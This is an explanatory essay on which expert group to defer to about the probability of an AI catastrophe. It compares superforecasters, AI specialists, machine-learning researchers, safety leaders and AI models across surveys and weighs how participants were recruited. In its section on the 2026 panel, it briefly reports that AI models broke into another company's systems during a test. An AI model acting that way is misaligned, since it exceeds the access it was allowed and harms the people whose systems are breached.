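# Which expert group to defer to on the probability of an AI catastrophe

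## What does it mean to defer to experts, and who are the candidates here?

Some researchers believe that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a disaster on the scale of a world war or worse. They are mostly concerned about future systems that match or exceed people at planning, scientific research and persuasion, and that could cause such a disaster if their builders fail to control them or someone misuses them. No such disaster has happened, so its probability can't be calculated from past frequency. Anyone who wants a probability has to work through the arguments or rely on someone else's estimate.

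Deferring to experts means adopting their answer in place of one's own. People do this constantly with medicines and bridges, and it works well because the experts largely agree, but experts disagree about AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought specialists and skilled general forecasters together for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI. Anyone who wants to defer to experts on this threat therefore has to decide which group to defer to.

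*Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk* is a personal essay by a doctoral researcher in this position. The writer puts the chance of AI at or above human level within 10 to 40 years between 5% and 95%, and the chance of permanent catastrophic harm, given such AI, between 0.1% and 95%. Multiplying the two gives a range of 0.005% to about 90%. The writer admits to changing opinions depending on what they are reading, and would rather defer to people who know more, but cannot decide who those people are.

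### Modest epistemology

Modest epistemology is the view that people should normally adopt the balance of opinion among relevant experts and peers, giving their own opinion no extra weight. Gregory Lewis, a former doctor who works on biological risks, defended a strong form of it in 2017. In his argument, a credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, an epistemic peer is someone equally well placed to judge a question, and an epistemic superior is someone better placed.

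Lewis begins with two peers, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. Even after they share everything they noticed about it, Adam's credence is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. An onlooker who knows only that they are equally good judges has no reason to favour either and should settle on 0.6. Over ten thousand such trees, an onlooker who split the difference would make smaller errors on average than one who always sided with Adam. Adam has the same information as the onlooker about who is the better judge, so Lewis concludes that he should move to 0.6 too. Adam should not then adjust the average because of the shape of the leaves, since he already took that into account in reaching 0.8 and would be counting it twice.

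Lewis grants that simple averaging is only an approximation. Suppose two people each see a different one of two tossed coins land heads, and each reports a credence of 1/2 that both coins are heads. Once they hear each other's reports, both should raise their credence to 1, because neither would have said 1/2 after seeing tails.

Larger groups help because individual errors partly cancel when averaged. If *n* people make independent errors that centre on the truth, with standard deviation σ, the typical error of their average is σ/√*n*, which is about a third of one person's error with ten people and a tenth with a hundred. The errors must be independent and centred on the truth because averaging doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. Lewis says people should defer to their superiors rather than compromise with them, just as a person who owns a sundial and can see an atomic clock should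 go by the clock.

His working rule is to find the plausible expert class for a question, believe its answer if the members agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. For AI catastrophe, following that rule means either accepting a very wide range or looking for a class that deserves more weight than the others.

When people defer to one another, the same opinion can be counted more than once, so Lewis separates two numbers. An own-lights credence is the probability a person reaches from the arguments alone, before allowing for what others think. An all-things-considered credence is the probability they hold after allowing for it. Suppose Adam's credence is 0.8, and Beatrice has moved from 0.4 to 0.6 out of respect for him. A third peer, Charlie, whose own judgment is 0.4, averages all three numbers and gets 0.6. If Beatrice had reported her own-lights credence, the average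 would have been 0.53. Charlie's average counts Adam's opinion one and a half times, because Beatrice's 0.6 is already an average of her view and Adam's. Lewis recommends publishing the own-lights credence, which helps others pool opinions correctly, and using the all-things-considered credence for one's own decisions. Experts who answer a survey about AI may give either, so a reader who adopts the group's median usually cannot tell how much of it the members borrowed from one another.

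The main opposing view, which philosophers call steadfastness, is that a person who has examined the arguments may keep their own conclusion even after learning that equally capable people reject it. Its defenders can point to outsiders who were right against the authorities, and to professions that reward something other than accuracy. They can also argue that widespread deference lets mistakes spread unchecked, and that choosing whom to defer to is arguably itself a private judgment. Lewis answers that deference only has to do better on average, and that mavericks are wrong more often than they are right. He also concedes that only a minority of epistemologists hold views like his, so a modest person who deferred to them on this question would become less modest.

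His argument is compelling when people already agree on who the better judges are. They don't agree on this for AI catastrophe, so it matters a good deal what each group's members did to qualify.

### Four candidate groups

Machine-learning researchers are people who publish research on building or understanding AI systems, whatever their view of the risk. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs improve by training on data, and it produced today's leading systems. People enter the group by writing papers that reviewers accept. AI Impacts, a research organisation, uses this test for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which it sends to people who have published at leading AI venues. An accepted paper is good evidence of technical competence, since competent people have checked the work, but it is no evidence that the researcher has thought about how an AI system might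 kill a billion people. *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk* reports that AI researchers and other clever people who comment on the subject have often not considered the arguments they attack.

An alignment researcher works on making advanced AI systems do what people intend, or on the risk that they will not. People enter the field by choosing the problem and finding an employer, funder or university willing to support their work, and they don't have to pass a qualifying exam. The neighbouring field of existential-risk studies is defined just as loosely. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a book chapter on how scholars estimate such risks, includes both researchers at institutes devoted to the subject and anyone who consciously directs their research towards it.

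Being an alignment researcher is evidence that someone has known the arguments for a long time and found them alarming. *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk* raises the worry that these researchers entered the field because they were already concerned, and that they may have grown more biased since. This self-selection makes their concern weaker evidence of danger, but it doesn't show that the concern is mistaken, because someone who studied the question impartially and found the danger real might well make the same career choice. The two research groups also overlap, because some alignment researchers publish at machine-learning venues.

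Forecasting tournaments identify superforecasters by their accuracy over many questions, most of them short-run and geopolitical, and don't require a degree in the subject. Contestants give a probability for each dated question, such as whether a government will fall by December. Once the outcome is known, the organisers can score the forecast with a measure such as the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 and a forecast of 0.4 scores 0.36.

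Of the four memberships, this one is the most direct evidence of accuracy, but *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, FRI's notice of the XPT results, describes superforecasters as having a record of accuracy "over short time horizons".

Other general forecasters are a much looser group. Anyone can open an account on Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts on thousands of questions, so being a user is almost no evidence of forecasting skill. Any reason to defer to Metaculus must come from its combined forecasts and their past accuracy. Small teams such as Samotsvety, whose members have done well in forecasting competitions, fall somewhere between the open platforms and the superforecasters.

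Published studies do not always keep to these four groups. The specialists in the XPT, for instance, came from several fields relevant to existential risk. One study's figure for "experts" may come from quite different people than another's.

### How a layperson can compare experts

A layperson cannot check a proof about neural networks, and may be no better able to check a forecast for 2100. Goldman (2001), in the philosophy paper *Experts*, considers the general case of a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has neither a usable opinion on the subject nor the time to form one. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might still have for choosing between them. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends nearly the same list to policy makers, as questions to ask.

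A layperson deciding which expert to trust can naturally start with the experts' arguments. A homeowner listening to two surveyors argue over a crack in a wall may not know whether clay soil shrinks as much as one of them claims, but can notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered. Goldman considers this a reasonable but inconclusive sign of greater knowledge, and acknowledges that polish can create the same impression. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a real expert every time, unless the expert also debates well.

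Agreement from other experts is worth something only to the extent that they did not simply copy one another. A patient gains a lot from a second doctor who repeats the tests and very little from one who only reads the first doctor's letter. Goldman's own example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. He backs it with a short derivation. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe a claim H. On learning this, a novice should multiply the odds of H by

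[P(X believes H | H) ÷ P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)]

where the upright bar means "given". If Y believes whatever X believes, the right-hand bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing. Suppose each expert accepts true claims of this sort 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time, and the novice starts at even odds. X's opinion brings the novice to 80%. Y's agreement raises that to about 94% if Y judged independently, and leaves it at 80% if Y copied.

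A second expert's agreement with a first adds some evidence even if the two are only partly independent. The second only has to be likelier to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. According to Levy, outsiders can hardly tell whether this is so, because scientists have to rely on each other's work, each field has its own pattern of reliance, and it takes a specialist to know when the reliance has become excessive. In the case of AI, *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk* says that agreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist, would carry little weight if it came from someone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

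A credential summarises other experts' opinions of its holder, so someone who checks that an electrician holds a licence is trusting the examiners who issued it. Nobody issues a licence in predicting AI catastrophe, and a doctorate in machine learning certifies only knowledge of machine learning.

The novice looks for interests and biases that might lead an expert to shade the truth. Defence lawyers may hire the same expert witness repeatedly, which gives that witness a financial reason to keep pleasing them. Goldman also cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A bias that runs through a whole field is harder to spot, because the members' agreement looks like confirmation. Machine-learning researchers plausibly have a stake in their technology's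 good reputation, and alignment researchers plausibly have one in public concern about it.

Goldman thinks track record may be the novice's best evidence. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day could see whether it happened. Similarly, a driver who doesn't know why the car won't start can tell whether the mechanic has fixed it. Repeated success is hard to put down to luck when there were many possible wrong answers. Existential risk offers few such checks, so whatever track record a group has comes from questions other than AI catastrophe. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the domain as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

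The five kinds of evidence favor different groups. Superforecasters have the best-documented record, machine-learning researchers have the strongest technical credentials, and alignment researchers have known the arguments longest. Goldman does not say how to weigh these advantages against each other, and Levy doubts that a layperson could do so. Levy accepts that the criteria are sensible and that people use them, but he thinks they mainly help people extend trust they already have, which is little use to someone who does not yet know whom to trust.

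### What the estimates are estimates of

Anyone who has picked a group must still check which outcome its members had in mind. The forecasting studies define an AI catastrophe as an AI-caused event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, or more than 800 million people at the present population. The XPT defines AI extinction as AI reducing the human population below 5,000. An existential catastrophe is the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term prospects, whether or not humanity goes extinct. Disempowerment is a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, and some surveys count it together with extinction.

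An AI catastrophe and an existential catastrophe can each happen without the other. If an AI-designed disease killed a billion people and civilisation recovered within a century, that would be an AI catastrophe but none of the more severe outcomes. If AI systems permanently took over every government and left everyone alive, that would be disempowerment and, on most views, an existential catastrophe, but neither an AI catastrophe nor AI extinction.

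Estimates depend heavily on the outcome being forecast. The median superforecaster in the XPT gave 2.13% to an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 0.38% to AI extinction by the same date. Comparing one group's extinction figure with another's catastrophe figure could therefore suggest a fivefold disagreement between groups that agree completely. Deadlines also matter, since the superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe by 2030 was only 0.01%. Some estimates are also conditional. The second of the two ranges in *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk* assumes that human-level AI will arrive, so readers must multiply it by the chance of that arrival before comparing it with an unconditional estimate.

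## How far apart are the groups' estimates?

In two studies, FRI asked AI specialists and superforecasters the same questions about AI catastrophe, with the same deadlines. The specialists' median estimate for 2100 was about six times the superforecasters' in 2022 and about twice theirs in 2026. Machine-learning researchers and leaders in AI safety have given higher figures in other surveys, but they were answering different questions.

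### The 2022 tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI. The others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run threats to humanity. FRI reported specialists' forecasts on their own subject separately, so the expert figures for AI come from only 30 people on catastrophe and 29 on extinction, compared with 88 superforecasters. With so few experts, recruiting a handful of different ones could have noticeably changed their median.

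Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, they could read another team's arguments and revise their forecasts again. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, adds that each team had to summarise its arguments in writing and that FRI gave prizes for good rationales.

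FRI could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasters, so it used reciprocal scoring for deadlines after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted this best scored highest. The superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about 2%, so someone who guessed they would say 3% would have beaten someone who guessed 15%. This method rewards people for thinking hard about what informed people will conclude, but it doesn't test forecasts against events. According to Hadshar, there is evidence that people who do well at it also forecast short-run events well, but it is unclear whether this holds over decades.

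For 2100, the AI experts' medians were 12% for AI catastrophe and 3% for AI extinction, compared with 2.13% and 0.38% for the superforecasters. The experts' medians were 5.6 times as high for catastrophe and 7.9 times as high for extinction. Hadshar gives these ratios as around four and around ten, but the medians in the same post don't support those numbers.

The ratios are much larger for earlier deadlines. The experts put the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 at 5% and the superforecasters put it at 0.73%, a ratio of about 7. For extinction by 2050, the medians were 1.1% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 37. For a catastrophe by 2030, the experts gave 0.35% and the superforecasters 0.01%, a ratio of 35. The largest ratio, 200, is for extinction by 2030, which the experts put at 0.02% (one in 5,000) and the superforecasters at 0.0001% (one in a million).

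The two groups' estimates of extinction by 2030 differed by a factor of 200, but both were tiny, so the gap was only 0.02 percentage points. The gap was almost 10 points for catastrophe by 2100, where the ratio was 6. Few people have much practice at telling a one-in-5,000 risk from a one-in-a-million risk, so of the six ratios, the one for extinction by 2030 is probably the least reliable.

Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median estimates how likely its members thought near-total extinction would be if a catastrophe happened. The result is 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. This is rough, since the two medians may come from different people, but it suggests that the groups mostly disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all.

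The experts also gave a higher probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, but by a smaller factor of about 2. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives medians of 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters. The superforecasters put the probability of a catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their estimate for AI, although they thought AI was more likely to cause extinction.

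Some of the disagreement was about when advanced AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the economy just as profoundly. Among the people who answered, this assumption raised the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was then 6 times the superforecasters', down from about 9 times. For extinction by 2200, under the same assumption, the medians were 3% and 7%, so the experts' was just over twice as high. Many superforecasters apparently saw a risk not far below the experts' but expected it to arrive later. The evidence for this is thin, because only about 20 AI experts answered and FRI did not define "extinction"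 in this survey.

The two groups agreed more closely about priorities. FRI asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear risk ahead of AI only when FRI asked them, after the tournament, to divide $50 billion in an imaginary world that was spending nothing on any of these risks.

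### The 2026 panel

FRI asked about AI catastrophe again in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that it began in 2025. The panel started with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part. The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included a question about AI catastrophe, defined almost exactly as in the XPT (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*).

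The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) report *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) says the median expert gave such a catastrophe a probability of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The superforecasters' medians were 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%, according to Insider.gr, a Greek news site that republished a Bloomberg article on the survey. A translated news report is a weaker source than FRI itself, but its expert medians match FRI's, which is some reason to trust its superforecaster figures. On these figures, the experts' medians were 3 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 2.3 times for 2050 and 2.1 times for 2100. None of these forecasts was conditional on a particular pace of AI progress, although FRI also asked for some that were.

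The order of the two groups reversed for smaller disasters. FRI asked for the probability that, before the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median expert 62%, while the public's figure was 35%. Both groups gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035. They also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The superforecasters on this panel are willing to predict serious harm from AI, and they differ from the experts mainly over harm on the largest scale.

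All these answers predate OpenAI's disclosure in late July 2026 that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Some panellists may have changed their estimates since.

### Machine-learning researchers and AI safety leaders

ESPAI reaches far more AI specialists than either FRI study. AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its methods *FAQ*. Researchers answered the fourth survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Portfolio.hu, a Hungarian financial news site, reports that the analysis covers 1,580 respondents.

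The survey had three versions of its question about the worst outcomes, which drew 1,489 answers in total. In the general version, researchers estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. In 2023, 1,321 researchers had answered the same question with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The means are higher than the medians because some researchers gave very high figures, which raise a mean more than a median.

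Researchers also disagree widely among themselves. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of those in the 2024 survey gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. That 25-fold difference between the quartiles of a single group is larger than the sixfold difference between the XPT's two medians for catastrophe by 2100. Murphy and colleagues similarly found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half the total variation in LEAP's expert forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Someone who adopts a group's median is therefore using a number that many of its members would reject.

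A researcher can put the probability of extinction or disempowerment at 10% and still worry more about other things. Portfolio.hu mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question.

The closest recent figures for alignment researchers come from a survey of attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security. The organisers describe them as leaders and key thinkers on AI safety and existential risk, so some of them work on policy or on other threats. The organisers surveyed them in February, before the event, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more.

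The organisers did not ask specifically about AI. Attendees who feared a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would have included those too, so the figure for AI alone would have been 25% or lower. The 25% is also not the probability of extinction. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

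An audience with a strong interest in the subject can give even higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an event at Harvard where the organisers asked people a slightly reworded version of the ESPAI question as they arrived. The median answer was in the 40–60% band.

### Other general forecasters, and AI models

Hadshar lists two Metaculus forecasts beside the XPT results. Metaculus users gave a 3.99% chance that an AI failure would reduce the human population by more than 10% by 2100, which is about twice the XPT superforecasters' median and a third of the AI experts'. They gave a 1.9% chance of extinction from AI by the same date, which is five times the superforecasters' median and closer to the experts' 3%. Users can revise their forecasts at any time, so these figures are best read as dating from around the time of the XPT.

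Other forecasters have gone much higher. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a group of nine "expert forecasters" who in 2023 put the probability of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom the newspaper interviewed, suspects that the XPT superforecasters' figures are closer to the truth, but concludes that such predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless".

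Her conclusion is somewhat persuasive, since an impartial person could not easily guess which number a new group of forecasters would produce. But the two groups were forecasting different things. The nine forecasters had an extra century for the catastrophe to happen, and in FRI's follow-up survey the superforecasters' own median for extinction tripled when the deadline moved from 2100 to 2200. Adjusting for this would shrink the difference, though it probably still wouldn't be small.

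AI models now forecast well enough that deferring to them is also worth considering. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. In September the institute began publishing the median forecast of four leading models, which it calls the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). The first AIRO medians for an AI catastrophe were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, well above those of the LEAP experts. The individual models' forecasts also differed. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

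The models' estimates should not be treated as independent evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the ESPAI question, and warns that the answers probably echo the models' training data, including published polls of experts. The 10% in the title equals the researchers' median in the latest ESPAI, but the match may be partly due to researchers' earlier answers appearing in that training data. The paper's human comparison uses answers from the 1,321 researchers in the 2023 ESPAI rather than a new survey.

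### Which figures can be compared

The table gives the medians for the main groups. Where a row has several horizons, the medians follow in the same order.

| Group | Study and date | Sample size | Outcome | Horizon | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | XPT, June–October 2022 | 88 | AI catastrophe | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.01% / 0.73% / 2.13% |
| AI experts | XPT, June–October 2022 | 30 | AI catastrophe | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.35% / 5% / 12% |
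| Superforecasters | LEAP, May–June 2026 | Panel of about 60 | AI catastrophe | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.1% / 0.88% / 2.4% |
| AI experts | LEAP, May–June 2026 | Panel of 339 at launch | AI catastrophe | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
| AI models | AIRO, September 2026 | 4 | AI catastrophe | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% |
| Metaculus users | Listed with the XPT results | Not stated | AI catastrophe | 2100 | 3.99% |
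| Superforecasters | XPT, June–October 2022 | 88 | AI extinction | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.0001% / 0.03% / 0.38% |
| AI experts | XPT, June–October 2022 | 29 | AI extinction | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.02% / 1.1% / 3% |
| Metaculus users | Listed with the XPT results | Not stated | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 1.9% |
| Machine-learning researchers | ESPAI, 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | None | 5% |
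| Machine-learning researchers | ESPAI, December 2024 | Not stated (1,489 across three versions of the question) | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | None | 10% |
| AI safety leaders | Summit survey, February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

The safest comparisons are between superforecasters and AI experts within the same study, because both groups answered the same question at the same time. The XPT and LEAP questions are similar enough to compare, but the panels had different members. The AIRO question is also close to LEAP's. The Metaculus figures are less comparable because they concern AI failures and might not count killings by a person who deliberately used AI.

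The ESPAI rows can't be ranked against the catastrophe rows. ESPAI's question includes disempowerment and sets no deadline, both of which raise its figure, but it excludes AI catastrophes from which civilisation recovers, which lowers it. So although machine-learning researchers said 10% and LEAP's experts said 5%, the researchers aren't necessarily twice as worried.

Machine-learning researchers and AI safety leaders answered more similar questions, since both estimated the probability of extinction or disempowerment. The safety leaders' median was 2.5 times the researchers'. The leaders counted every cause, which would raise their figure relative to the researchers', but only up to 2100, which would lower it. As a rough estimate, the two groups differ by a factor of two or three.

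Loosening the definition of catastrophe can change the estimates far more than switching expert groups. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts rated 24 risks from AI in late 2025. They judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, by 2030 under business as usual. LEAP's experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, but LEAP's definition requires about 800 times as many deaths.

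### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 5.6 times the superforecasters' in the XPT and 2.1 times in LEAP. Nearly all of this narrowing came from the experts, whose median fell from 12% to 5%. The superforecasters' median rose slightly, from 2.13% to 2.4%.

For a catastrophe by 2030, the ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' fell from 35 to 3, nearly all because the superforecasters' median rose from 0.01% to 0.1%. It rose even though almost half the time to the deadline had passed. The experts' median fell only from 0.35% to 0.3%.

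FRI surveyed different panels in the XPT and LEAP, so the figures can't show whether experts have become less worried about the long run or superforecasters more worried about the next few years. The XPT's expert median came from 30 AI specialists who had signed up for months of work on existential risk, while LEAP began with more than ten times as many experts from a wider range of jobs. A panel like LEAP's might have given about 5% in 2022 as well.

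Studies that kept the same people or the same recruitment method suggest growing concern about AI, or at least higher expectations of it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the same LEAP members' answers in the first and eighth waves about how much AI will matter. The share of experts who thought it most likely to be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common answer moved from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". This is only indirect evidence about risk, because a technology can matter enormously without causing a catastrophe. ESPAI provides more direct evidence. Its median risk estimate doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, although each survey had its own set of respondents. That doubling would be hard to explain if specialists in general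 had become much less worried since 2022, so the drop from 12% to 5% probably has more to do with who was on the panels than with people changing their minds.

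## How much of the gap comes from who was recruited and how they were asked?

Each group's median comes from the people who agreed to answer, and other recruits might have given a different one. The Harvard audience is an extreme case, with a median of about 50%, ten times that of the 2023 ESPAI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists several likely reasons for the difference. The audience came from a different population and had chosen to attend. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question and asked people to pick a range of probabilities instead of giving any number they liked. The two surveys were also separated by more than two years of AI progress. Nobody can say how much each difference contributed. The main studies have the same problem to a lesser degree.

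### Who joined the XPT

According to FRI's report on the XPT, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists look for the most effective ways of doing good, and many consider AI one of the gravest threats to humanity. The 42% covers all the experts, including those who work on nuclear weapons and climate, so the share among the AI specialists may have been higher or lower.

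The AI experts' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, so about half of them gave at least that much. If 42% of the experts had been to a meetup and all of those people gave 12% or more, then another 8% of the group, or about one in seven of those who had never been to a meetup, must have done the same. One in seven superforecasters in a sample might well give an estimate that high, so the people who had been to a meetup could in principle account for the whole gap. But that would require nearly all of them to have given high estimates, which is a strong assumption about people who may have gone only once.

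Some participants have also criticized the superforecaster group. One wrote afterwards that FRI had apparently counted them as a superforecaster although they weren't one. Others remembered careless answers, such as a higher probability for an event by 2030 than by 2050. These few people each saw only their own team, and a handful of careless answers would barely move the median of 88 forecasters. Still, these accounts are a reason not to assume that every member of the group had an outstanding record.

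### Who joined LEAP

FRI recruited more widely for LEAP. Murphy and colleagues count 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers among the original 339 experts. FRI looked for highly cited authors, contributors to leading AI models and staff at think tanks such as Brookings and RAND. It weighted the four professions equally in the results, so economists and policy researchers together account for half the total weight.

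Economists and policy researchers could have pulled the median down from the XPT's 12% to LEAP's 5%, but only if they worry much less about AI than technical experts do. Suppose the technical half of the panel had a median of 12% and the other half a median of 2%, with equally wide proportional spreads. The median of the whole panel would then be √(12% × 2%), or about 4.9%. The two halves would have to differ sixfold, slightly more than the experts and superforecasters did in 2022.

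FRI found no such split in the first three waves, which mostly concerned AI progress and its effects. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between pairs of professions (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The professions might still disagree about catastrophe, but the mix of professions probably isn't the main reason for the lower figure.

The difference in commitment seems a more likely reason. The XPT's months of work would mostly have attracted people who already took existential risk seriously, whereas LEAP offers experts $2,000 a year for monthly surveys about AI in general, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early ones. Even so, people with ties to effective altruism were more likely than others to respond. They made up 14% of the people FRI first set out to invite and 28% of those who responded. FRI deliberately defined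 these ties broadly, to include anyone working on AI safety, so these percentages are not comparable with the XPT's 42%.

Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving those respondents less weight, and report that it made no meaningful difference to the results of the first three waves. That is more reassuring about forecasts of electricity use or mathematics benchmarks than about forecasts of catastrophe, where the answers of people in the movement are more likely to differ from those of other respondents.

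Staff of the leading AI companies were harder to recruit. They made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents, and only 57 of the 1,640 industry professionals on FRI's full lists took part, compared with 96 of the 881 policy specialists. FRI invited 67 superforecasters and about 60 joined, so worried superforecasters declining to take part can't explain the group's low estimates in LEAP, although people who took up geopolitical forecasting may differ from everyone else.

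### Who answered the researchers' survey

ESPAI has a much larger sample than either FRI study, but most of the people it contacts don't reply. For the latest survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it had a sample of 1,580 (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15% and a sample of 2,778.

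AI Impacts believes that its survey, ESPAI, under-represents researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less at the venues where it finds people to survey. ESPAI and LEAP therefore both have too few people with inside knowledge of the newest systems. It isn't clear whether including more of them would raise or lower the median. They may know of dangers that outsiders don't, but they have also chosen to build the technology, so they may be less worried about it.

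Critics have mostly suspected a bias towards alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers objected to how the questions were framed and to AI Impacts' funding, part of which came from organisations that promote effective altruism. AI Impacts replies that it can easily get such funding without pleasing anyone, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents $50 each, which attracts people with no special interest in the subject.

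It also gives reasons to doubt that worried researchers were more likely to respond. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and human extinction first came up on the third page of questions. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as everyone else's.

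This last check makes it very unlikely that AI safety enthusiasts produced the 5%. It doesn't show what the other 85% of researchers would have said, and some of them may have ignored the email because they consider such surveys silly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as the average researcher and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers with a first degree from Asia also responded less often, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so the result would have been higher if more of them had responded.

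Even a large response bias would leave many researchers concerned. Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents across the three versions of the 2024 question gave a probability of at least 10%. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to respond as the others, their true share of everyone invited would be about 34%, or about 26% if they were three times as likely. The median would be below 10% in both cases, but at least a quarter of those invited would still see at least a 10% chance of something as bad as extinction.

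### Who counts as a safety leader

The 2026 survey of safety leaders covers a smaller and more closely connected group. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people who largely shared a worldview, given them memos by central figures in that circle, and then presented the results as the opinion of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. An organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for such views, but doubted that the memos had much influence, since many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading them.

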